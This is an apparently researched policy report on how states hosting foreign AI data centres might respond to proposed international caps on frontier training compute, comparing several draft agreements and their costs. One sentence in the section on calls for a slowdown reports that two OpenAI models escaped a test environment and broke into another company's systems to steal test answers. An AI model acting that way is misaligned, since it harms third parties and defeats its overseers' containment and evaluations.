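# Would countries that host foreign AI data centres join an international limit on frontier training?

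## What a training limit would ask of a country that hosts the chips

An international limit on frontier training would be an agreement among governments to restrict the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. No such agreement exists. Proposals for one usually start from the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips and nearly all of the leading AI companies. But several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, now have or are building very large computing sites that foreign companies help pay for and fill with imported chips. A country with such a site on its territory is a host state, whoever owns the building, the chips or the models. If the large powers agreed on a limit, each host state would have to join it, bargain for better terms or stay out.

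### Training, inference and compute

A current AI model is, at its core, a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers use thousands of specialised chips to run text, images and other data through the model, measure how far each output misses its target and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. Frontier training is training at or beyond the capability of the best existing models. In inference, which follows training, the developer copies the finished parameters to other machines and runs the model there, for example to answer users' questions. The same chips can do either job, but a frontier run needs many chips working closely together on one task, whereas inference splits into millions of small tasks that can run wherever chips are free. The distinction has become less clear because developers now train models partly on answers that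 the models themselves produce, so a training run includes a good deal of inference.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and for any one run it comes to roughly:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

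The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever the make of the chip. A well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of the H100's full speed. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 145 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 200,000 would need about two weeks. xAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

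Drafters write limits in terms of chips and compute because chips are physical, expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few places. Nobody can count algorithms at a border, and data travels as files. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The developer Anthropic, in an essay on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

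Training compute is only a proxy for capability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. As methods improve, a fixed FLOP limit would allow increasingly capable models. The coalition, meaning the states that have joined an agreement and enforce it, would probably have to lower the limit over time, so a host that signed would be accepting a restriction likely to tighten.

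### Who can stop a training run

At a common type of site, a local firm owns the land, the building and the power connection. An American cloud company owns the chips and rents them out, and an AI developer rents enough of them to train a model. The US government licenses the export of the chips, and the host state issues the permits. One company may fill two of these roles, and the host state sometimes owns the local firm, but each role still carries its own powers.

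| Party | What it has | How it could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Permits, courts, police, influence over the grid | Order the companies to end the run, or cut the power, which stops inference too |
| Site owner | Land, building, electricity, cooling | Shut the tenant out, if the lease or the law allows |
| Chip owner | The machines and the customer records | Cut off one customer and leave the rest running |
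| AI developer | The model, the code, the engineers | End the run, or move it to another site |
| Licensing government | Export licences, authority over its own companies | Withhold further chips, or order its companies to end the service |

The chip owner has the most precise control. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

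A host state has broad but imprecise powers over the data centres on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the policies of 47 countries and territories with their actual positions in the AI supply chain. It distinguishes activity on a country's soil from activity by firms headquartered there, and notes that neither connection alone establishes government control. International law gives a state authority over what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and over its own companies abroad (the nationality principle), so two governments can have valid claims to authority over the same machines.

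*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and records who operates each one, meaning who runs the facility or sells its cloud services. Using investment as a proxy for computing capacity, it finds that American companies operated 48% of the total, and 56% of the capacity in projects with AI uses. Domestic operators had a confirmed 11% of the total. Every AI project whose chips could be identified used American designs. The paper adds the American-run share abroad to the 54% of world data-centre capacity on US soil, and estimates that American law could reach about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

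That last figure is uncertain because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024 and include planned sites, more than a third of the investment had no identifiable operator, and Chinese projects are hard to identify from public sources. A legal claim also does not amount to control, which Richardson and colleagues say depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates. Still, it is hard to dispute that a foreign government often has a legal claim over a data centre on another country's soil.

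A government that licenses chip exports has the most control over chips before they are exported. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has become the binding constraint on new computing capacity and that scarcity adds to American leverage. The US government can also set rules on who uses chips already abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Export controls can also affect AI developers. In mid-2026 they took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

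A host state can stop a training run on its soil, though doing so would have downsides, but it would struggle to keep one going against the wishes of an American cloud company, an American developer and the US government. Its consent matters more at sites with no American operator. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found projects worth over $10 billion with no identifiable American or Chinese company in charge.

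### The cap, the registry and the pause

A compute cap bans training runs that use more than a stated amount of compute; the draft agreements set the threshold at different levels. The host would need a law against larger runs and a way to find them. Inspectors could not tell from outside a data centre whether a run was above the cap, because they would see a building drawing a great deal of power either way. To apply the formula above, they would mainly need to know how many chips one customer used and for how long. The chip owner has those records, so the host must be able to demand and check them. National checks would not be enough, because a developer could do part of a run in one country, save the parameters and continue in another, with each part under the threshold. The host would therefore have to share its customers' records with the rest of the coalition.

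A cap on frontier training would not restrict inference or smaller training runs. These may make up most of the business at many sites, since much of the world's AI compute does not serve the leading developers, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch AI also warns that this could change within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

A compute registry is a duty to declare where AI chips are, who owns them and, in stricter versions, what the owners use them for. It doesn't forbid any training, so in its simple form the host loses little revenue. The burden is administrative, and Malaysia's experience suggests it is real. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce American export rules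 because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country, and Malaysia asked Washington for the importers' names. A government in that position could not complete even the simplest registry without help from the exporting country or the chip makers. Stricter versions could also deter cloud customers, who pay partly for confidentiality and may prefer a country that does not report what they do.

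A pause is a halt to frontier training for a period or until the parties meet stated conditions. The host would in effect enforce a cap at about the level of today's best models, with no certain end date. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference on machines that can do both, which is harder than counting machines. The cost would vary greatly from site to site. A data centre used mostly to answer users' questions could carry on, but one whose main tenant came to train frontier models would have to find inference customers or leave chips idle while they lose value as newer ones come out and loan interest falls due.

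### How computing capacity is divided

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The most recent country shares, dated October 2026, come from customs and production records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, or about 3 million H100-equivalents if the shares hold for Stanford HAI's total.

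Other measures give similar results. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI put the United States at roughly 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). China's share is less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

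A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, caution that customers reach many of these machines remotely, through cloud services. Conversely, counts of training may not show where it took place. In the data that the writer Poleg charts, the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute, but the chart assigns each model to the countries associated with it, so a run by an American company in Norway could count as American. These figures therefore cannot establish how much frontier training already takes place in host states.

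Installed capacity, meaning chips, buildings and power supply that already work, is much smaller than headlines about new sites suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chips may wait some time before anyone brings them online, so even delivery figures slightly overstate installed capacity. Announcements overstate it much more. Air Street Press tracked chips for Grace-Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia systems, and counted 100,128 running on 1 July 2026, less than 5% of the tracked total. Another 308,640 were being installed, and companies and governments had only announced the remaining 1.66 million. The largest programmes not yet running included up to 600,000 chips for the Saudi company HUMAIN, 260,000 for a South Korean national programme and 100,000 for a site in Norway.

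Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced gigawatt-scale sites in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, including 5 gigawatts at the UAE campus. All data centres in the United States consumed around 31 gigawatts in 2025, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Even so, *Compute Forecast* projects that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of compute at the end of the decade.

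Some published rankings appear to combine planned computing capacity with installed capacity. One from the data-graphics site Voronoi lists the UAE as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents from around 188,000 chips. That exceeds Stanford HAI's total for the whole world and would make each chip equivalent to more than 120 H100s.

Host states matter to a limit more for what they could run than for what they run today. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American lead as fragile, with grid capacity, permits and political opposition slowing construction in the United States while Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers. A limit that applied only in the United States and China would make those offers more attractive. The main reason a coalition would want host states to join is to prevent relocation, the movement of a restricted activity to states that do not limit it.

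### Calls for a slowdown, and the US-China talks

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown in AI development would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their chief worry, as Nolan describes it, was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

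In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress now. It proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wants companies to have time to make each model safe and outsiders to have time to confirm it, but he says expressly that this does not mean halting training. The scheme is awkward to apply to host states, because an American company's data centre in a Gulf monarchy would fall under the second step, which covers companies in democratic countries, and also under the third, which covers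 authoritarian governments.

The governments have gone less far. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but the meeting produced no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, ed., 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). AsiaOne reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, named one point of substance, that humans should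 always take part in military decisions made with AI. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

None of this limits training compute, and neither does domestic law. The European Union, California and New York regulate how companies develop frontier models, as the think tank Third Way notes, but they set no ceiling on the size of a run. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing. Wider diplomacy has focused more on access to AI than on restraint. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building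 first, while most of the others put safety first. That ranking suggests that many governments may want chips and skills in return for restraint. A benefit that a state receives for joining a coalition is called a side payment.

### The case against limits

One objection to a limit is that people would lose some of AI's benefits. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that not building AI deprives people of these benefits, among which he counts cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump complains that regulation could hamper innovation. A second objection is that if one side stops and the other cheats, the cheater wins. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should take care not to squander their lead in compute. Unless a slowdown also binds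 China, that position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for a slower pace.

Others doubt that the danger is established. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the July statement in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They accept that evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research, but they are unsure how much it will speed up the growth of capabilities, and they prefer measures that would be worth taking either way. Host states could also object that a limit agreed today would hold them near their present share of compute, when two countries have over 80% of it. The objection that restraint will only help rivals applies most directly to host states, because each large site outside the coalition gives members another reason to suspect it is true.

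### Five questions for each host

Host states differ too much for a single prediction. Their likely choices depend on the answers to five questions.

1. Who controls the chips? The answer turns on who owns and operates them, which government licensed them, and whether the host could run the site if the foreign companies left.
2. What does the host earn? Rent, taxes and electricity sales are the obvious part. Some governments also value computing power for their own companies, or the closer tie to Washington that comes with American chips.
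3. What would it lose by joining? A site built for frontier training has much more at stake in a cap or a pause than one that serves inference, and a registry could cost a host the customers who came for privacy.
4. What could others do if it refused? They might withhold chips, order their companies to end services or restrict trade. They might also decide that a side payment is cheaper.
5. Could it find other suppliers or customers? The main alternative to American chips is Chinese, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. New customers may be easier to find than new chips, particularly if a limit elsewhere leaves developers looking for somewhere to train.

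## What the draft agreements offer and threaten host states

Researchers outside government have written the most detailed plans for a training limit, and these plans differ widely in how they would treat host states. The strictest would ban large training runs everywhere, under the joint leadership of the United States and China. A milder one would let frontier training continue but allow advanced chips only into countries with approved regulation. A third would begin among middle powers, states with economic weight but no leading AI industry, and use trade to bring the superpowers in later.

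### Joining the MIRI draft

The strictest and most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Its staff believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it and describe their numbers as best guesses.

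The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could carry out smaller ones freely. For further training of a model that already exists when the agreement starts, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its day, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits low to leave a margin for better training methods.

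A host could still adapt an existing open model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP would train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens. That is plenty to improve the model's performance in a national language, but far too little to build a competitive model from scratch.

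An Indian or Saudi laboratory would need consent from the United States and China to train even a mid-sized national model. Before training starts, the host state would have to report the run to the coalition's technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

The draft also requires any group of linked or neighbouring chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with a cluster that small would make slow progress. Each member has 120 days to find every cluster above that limit, register its location, chip types and serial numbers, and gather scattered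 clusters into fewer sites. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their property and large data centres stay where they are, but the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them into somebody else's building and use them remotely.

Large commercial data centres would be the easiest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore depends on sales records, tip-offs and local police, which means it depends on how well the host's administration works. A government without records of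 its chip importers, such as Malaysia's, would struggle to meet the 120-day deadline alone.

Once the chips are in declared sites, inspectors have to determine how they are being used. They could use cameras and power meters, or slow the network links between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference. The draft also allows for remote switches that would let the coalition's leaders disable the chips. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must turn the chips off. This rule is a serious financial risk for a host whose data centres only run inference, because its income would depend on inspection technology that Scher and colleagues themselves consider immature.

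The host would also have little say in later changes. MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as a bilateral agreement that other nations would join afterwards. The United States and China form its Executive Council, decide by consensus and can amend the treaty for everyone, while other members may only recommend amendments. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous. The Council may admit more members, though, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI development might get seats. A large host could make a seat a condition of joining.

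In return, members would mainly get access to chips. The coalition would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Council members would pay for the central budget. In a post about states that stay outside, MIRI also suggests technical assistance for poorer members and time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful projects. Time on foreign clusters is worth little to a country that already has its own. For a host, the main benefit would be permission to keep its site running and to replace the chips as they age.

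Even that benefit is limited, because the Council may restrict the world's annual production of AI chips to what is needed for replacing old ones and for modest growth. A country with working data centres could tolerate this, but one that has announced most of its data centres and not yet built them would lose much of what it hoped to build.

One idea in the commentary, which Scher and colleagues left out of the treaty text, would favour hosts. To discourage a great power from quitting, the parties could move key computing infrastructure to third countries, where other members could confiscate or destroy it if that power withdrew. If negotiators took up this idea, the United States and China would need neutral hosts and could hardly expect them to do this for nothing. The hosts would also have to accept that any confiscation would take place on their soil.

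### Refusing to join

A country that refused to join would first lose its supply of new chips. MIRI also recommends that members ban imports of that country's AI services and restrict its access to raw materials for the AI supply chain. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans could follow. If these failed and there was credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, the draft would permit cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centres. MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join, so a big host should expect more of this pressure than a country without such chips.

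The draft defines violations broadly. Its parties would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, even if a holdout's data centre were only training a commercial model of 2025 size for an ordinary customer. The draft requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review it, but a holdout would have no vote in that review.

Refusing to join would also preserve less business than it seems to. Members must stop their own people and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, including by hosting it or supplying chips for it. If the United States were a member, an American company operating a data centre in a holdout country could not run prohibited training there, whatever the host government wanted. A holdout could continue such training only on chips that it or a company from another holdout controlled. Its researchers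 might still rent monitored chips in member countries. The draft leaves this open, although Scher and colleagues mention a ban as a further step.

Governments might accept all this if they were frightened enough. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, and notes that the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of a year's output at its peak. The comparison explains why a government might give up a profitable industry if it were convinced that superintelligence would kill its citizens, but it gives other governments little reason to do so. MIRI expects some states and technology companies to be openly hostile, and the coalition would have to rely on inducements and threats to deal with them.

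### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gentler exchange, modelled on the governance of nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also promotes peaceful nuclear technology. The new agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check compliance and help countries share in the benefits, for instance by building up skills and computing infrastructure. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, comparable to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose regulation of frontier AI the agency had certified could import advanced chips.

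This plan does not ban large training runs. Regulators would look more closely at runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Belfield intends that threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems a year. Members of the MIRI coalition, by contrast, would have to expect its thresholds to fall as methods improve.

To win certification, a host would need laws and a competent regulator. Developers would notify the regulator before a frontier run and might later need its permission. They would have to protect their models against theft and submit them to independent tests before release. The largest data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors would check the reports. Customers may dislike this, but Belfield describes a way for an auditor to find out whether a chip is in use without learning anything about the customer's work. The auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to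 a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared run.

The penalty falls on imports, so chips already in the country could presumably keep working. A host that had just filled a large site could ignore the agreement for several years, but one still waiting for most of its chips could not. The condition would affect Saudi Arabia at once, because HUMAIN's largest programme there is not yet running. Belfield's plan would work better the sooner governments adopted it, because it puts less pressure on hosts once their chips are installed.

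It also needs the chip-making countries to act together. Belfield thinks this would be easier than it is for nuclear goods. Each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. The main gap would be China. If it did not take part, a country that failed certification could order Chinese chips, although few are available now.

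Critics of an IAEA for AI object that governments in the 1950s broadly agreed on the nuclear danger and that no such agreement exists on frontier AI. Belfield replies that governments already share many security concerns and that the safety tests will provide evidence about the rest. This argument may take a while to persuade host countries, which would have to impose tests and audits on the companies they are trying to attract.

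A second part of the plan could hurt hosts more. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training as a joint public-private project, in highly secure facilities, and eventually fold other projects into it. A country outside that group might pass certification and receive its chips but still lose frontier training to one of the allies. It would keep inference and smaller training runs, much as it would under a cap.

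### Starting without the superpowers

The middle-power plan, published in late 2025, argues that most countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it, and that attaching themselves to a superpower in the hope that it will respect their independence afterwards is a bad bet. It proposes that they instead form their own coalition and deter everyone else from racing.

The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. India and the European Union together would just about meet both thresholds, because India has nearly a fifth of the world's people and the EU produces nearly a fifth of its output. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed lines in its AI research, all members would raise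 penalties simultaneously, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The drafters hope that each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying out, until a superpower preferred joining to being the last one outside. Members could borrow the MIRI draft's rules for inspections and limits on training.

For a host state, this is the riskiest of the plans. It would have to restrict trade with the country that designs and licenses its chips before that country had agreed to anything. Some middle powers could retaliate forcefully. MIRI names the Netherlands and Taiwan as controlling crucial links in the chip supply chain. A typical host can withhold only land, electricity and permits, and doing so would drive away the business it set out to attract.

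One critic argued that Washington has many ways to press governments one at a time, and could make an early exit attractive to each of them even if the members had promised to share the losses from retaliation. One of the drafters called this a good point and admitted that the first version of the plan did not address it. The drafter replied that very heavy penalties for members that defect might help, but that the plan needs governments that sincerely fear extinction or permanent rule by one or two superpowers, because pressure would easily overcome shallower motives.

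Heavy penalties for leaving would make governments more hesitant to join, starting with those that expected to come under the most pressure. A country whose data centres run on American chips under American licences would be an obvious target for such pressure, so it would have more reason to wait until a chip-making country or one of the superpowers had joined.

### What a cap would cost a 200-megawatt site

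How much a host gives up depends heavily on the level of the cap. Suppose that it has one data centre drawing 200 megawatts. At the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, such a site holds about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft rates each H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the whole site performs:

200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Dividing the size of a run by this speed gives the time that the run would take on the entire site.

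| Size of run (FLOP) | Limit proposed at this level | Time on the whole site | Runs of this size in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval needed (strictest plan) | 2 minutes | about 250,000 |
| 10²³ | Ban on further training of existing models (strictest plan) | 21 minutes | about 25,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban on new training (strictest plan) | 3.5 hours | about 2,500 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban (intermediate plan) | 35 hours | about 250 |
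| 10²⁶ | Extra scrutiny, no ban | 14 days | about 25 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban (highest cap) | 145 days | 2 or 3 |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which ban training above a compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in two others, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. If the site used faster, less precise arithmetic and ran at 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would reach the MIRI threshold in about an hour and a half.

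Suppose two customers want to train models at the site. The first is a national laboratory planning a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would occupy the site for 14 hours. The second is a foreign developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 72 days. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit both runs, a cap of 10²⁵ would permit only the laboratory's, and a cap of 10²⁴ would permit neither.

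The foreign developer's run would fill the site for a fifth of the year, so losing it would cost real money unless inference customers took over the machines. The laboratory's run earns almost nothing, but a government may care about it more, because governments often want the chips partly to train a model of their own. Lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would ease some of the coalition's worry about improving methods, but it would rule out such a model in every host that wants one. A cap of 10²⁵ would still exclude the leading developers. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had already passed that level by 2025.

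Both plans that contain the 10²⁷ FLOP cap also limit processing speed, so they allow less than the cap alone suggests. Aguirre's limit is 10²⁰ FLOP per second and that of Miotti and colleagues is 10¹⁹, equivalent to about 100,000 and 10,000 H100s at full speed. If inspectors counted top speed, the owner of the example site, which can reach 2 × 10²⁰, would have to divide it into at least two separate clusters under Aguirre's plan and about twenty under the other. At 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so in practice the speed limit would restrict training long before the cap did.

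The effect of a cap also depends on the size of the site. On the same assumptions, a 5-gigawatt campus would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in six days. A cap at that level would hardly affect the owner of one 200-megawatt building today, but it would constrain the very large sites that several hosts have announced and give developers less reason to build them.

### Whether a holdout's chips would wear out

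The MIRI plan depends on the coalition's position improving over time. MIRI argues that chips break down with use and become obsolete with age, so a holdout cut off from new chips would have fewer and fewer useful ones. That decline would happen, but training methods are also improving. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

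The two effects are easy to combine. If a holdout loses 15% of its chips a year, an assumed figure, and methods improve by a factor g each year, its effective computing power after t years is:

starting chips × (0.85 × g)ᵗ

Of the same 200,000 chips, about 123,000 would still work after three years. If methods had improved threefold each year, they could do the work of 3.3 million chips running the original methods. At the upper estimate of improvement, the holdout would pass that figure within the first year, and by the end of that year its remaining 170,000 chips would do the work of about 10 million. Wear alone would hold the country back only if methods improved by less than 18% a year. With threefold improvement, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to keep the holdout from gaining capability.

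Hardware wear alone would not contain a country that refused to join, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better training methods. Recent progress has been fast because companies and universities around the world published many of their results and tested ideas on enormous clusters. If members stopped that work, a holdout would have to make the advances itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff and think that a few hundred people may be critical. Few host states have close to that number.

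This is a good reply as long as the restrictions hold. MIRI concedes that a holdout's own research could in principle cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a state that is short of compute. A host with 200,000 chips is not short of compute, and it could offer researchers from member countries machines and freedom to work. To prevent such moves, the draft would make it illegal for members' citizens to assist banned research, wherever they are. Barnett accepts that researchers who moved to uncooperative states would undermine the controls, and warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

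The research rules also weaken one half of MIRI's original point. The draft restricts research on better AI chips as well as on better training methods. If the restrictions worked, the newest chips five years after signing would differ little from those available at signing. The holdout's chips would still wear out, but they would not become obsolete, so they would lose less of their commercial value than chips do today.

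A government planning to stay out could also stockpile chips, as Barnett notes states might do if they expected a ban. Negotiations would give notice of the ban, so a host with doubts about joining would have reason to speed up its orders during the talks. If the coalition were counting on holdouts' chips wearing out, it would need to control exports before the talks became serious.

### Leaving the agreement

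A cautious government will want to know how it could leave the agreement. The MIRI draft allows a country to withdraw after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula common in arms-control treaties. During the notice period, the country must send its large chip clusters to a place the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face sanctions and force if it works towards superintelligence.

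For a host, this amounts to giving up the industry. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the 200-megawatt site in the example holds chips worth about $6 billion. A foreign owner might ship them to a member country and continue operating there. The host would be left with a building, a power connection and any debt it had taken on to pay for them. It could therefore hardly threaten to withdraw to get better terms later, and would have to settle everything important before signing.

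The rule responds to Scher and colleagues' fear that a country might join, collect chips under the favourable terms for members and then leave to race for superintelligence. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They admit that their terms go beyond what they could find in earlier treaties.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, arrives at a four-month notice period from a different concern. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have accepted a compute cap, and a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free to respond before that state catches up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. A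 member that gave four months' notice when construction began could resume training at about the time a data centre built in four months opened. If the agreement required twelve months' notice, the member would have to wait another eight months.

Four months is short for an international agreement. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Finke cites from an earlier study require longer. He assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's purchase of chips, so good monitoring would justify a longer period. His reasoning also suggests that a single holdout's construction site might be the extraordinary event that lets the great powers leave. Hosts that had accepted the cap would then have turned away business for an agreement that no longer bound its main members.

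Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, so the case for including one weakens as more hosts join. He would instead give the agreement an end date. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. Lenders would find a fixed term easier to plan around than the MIRI draft's unlimited one. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so most of those in place at signing would be near the end of their working lives when the cap expired. A host that wanted to return to frontier training would have to pay for new ones.

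## The United Arab Emirates: a large site that depends on American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. American companies will supply its chips and run much of it. The site has also needed air defences since Iran attacked data centres in the region in March 2026. The UAE's response to a training limit would therefore depend heavily on who proposed it.

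### The campus in Abu Dhabi

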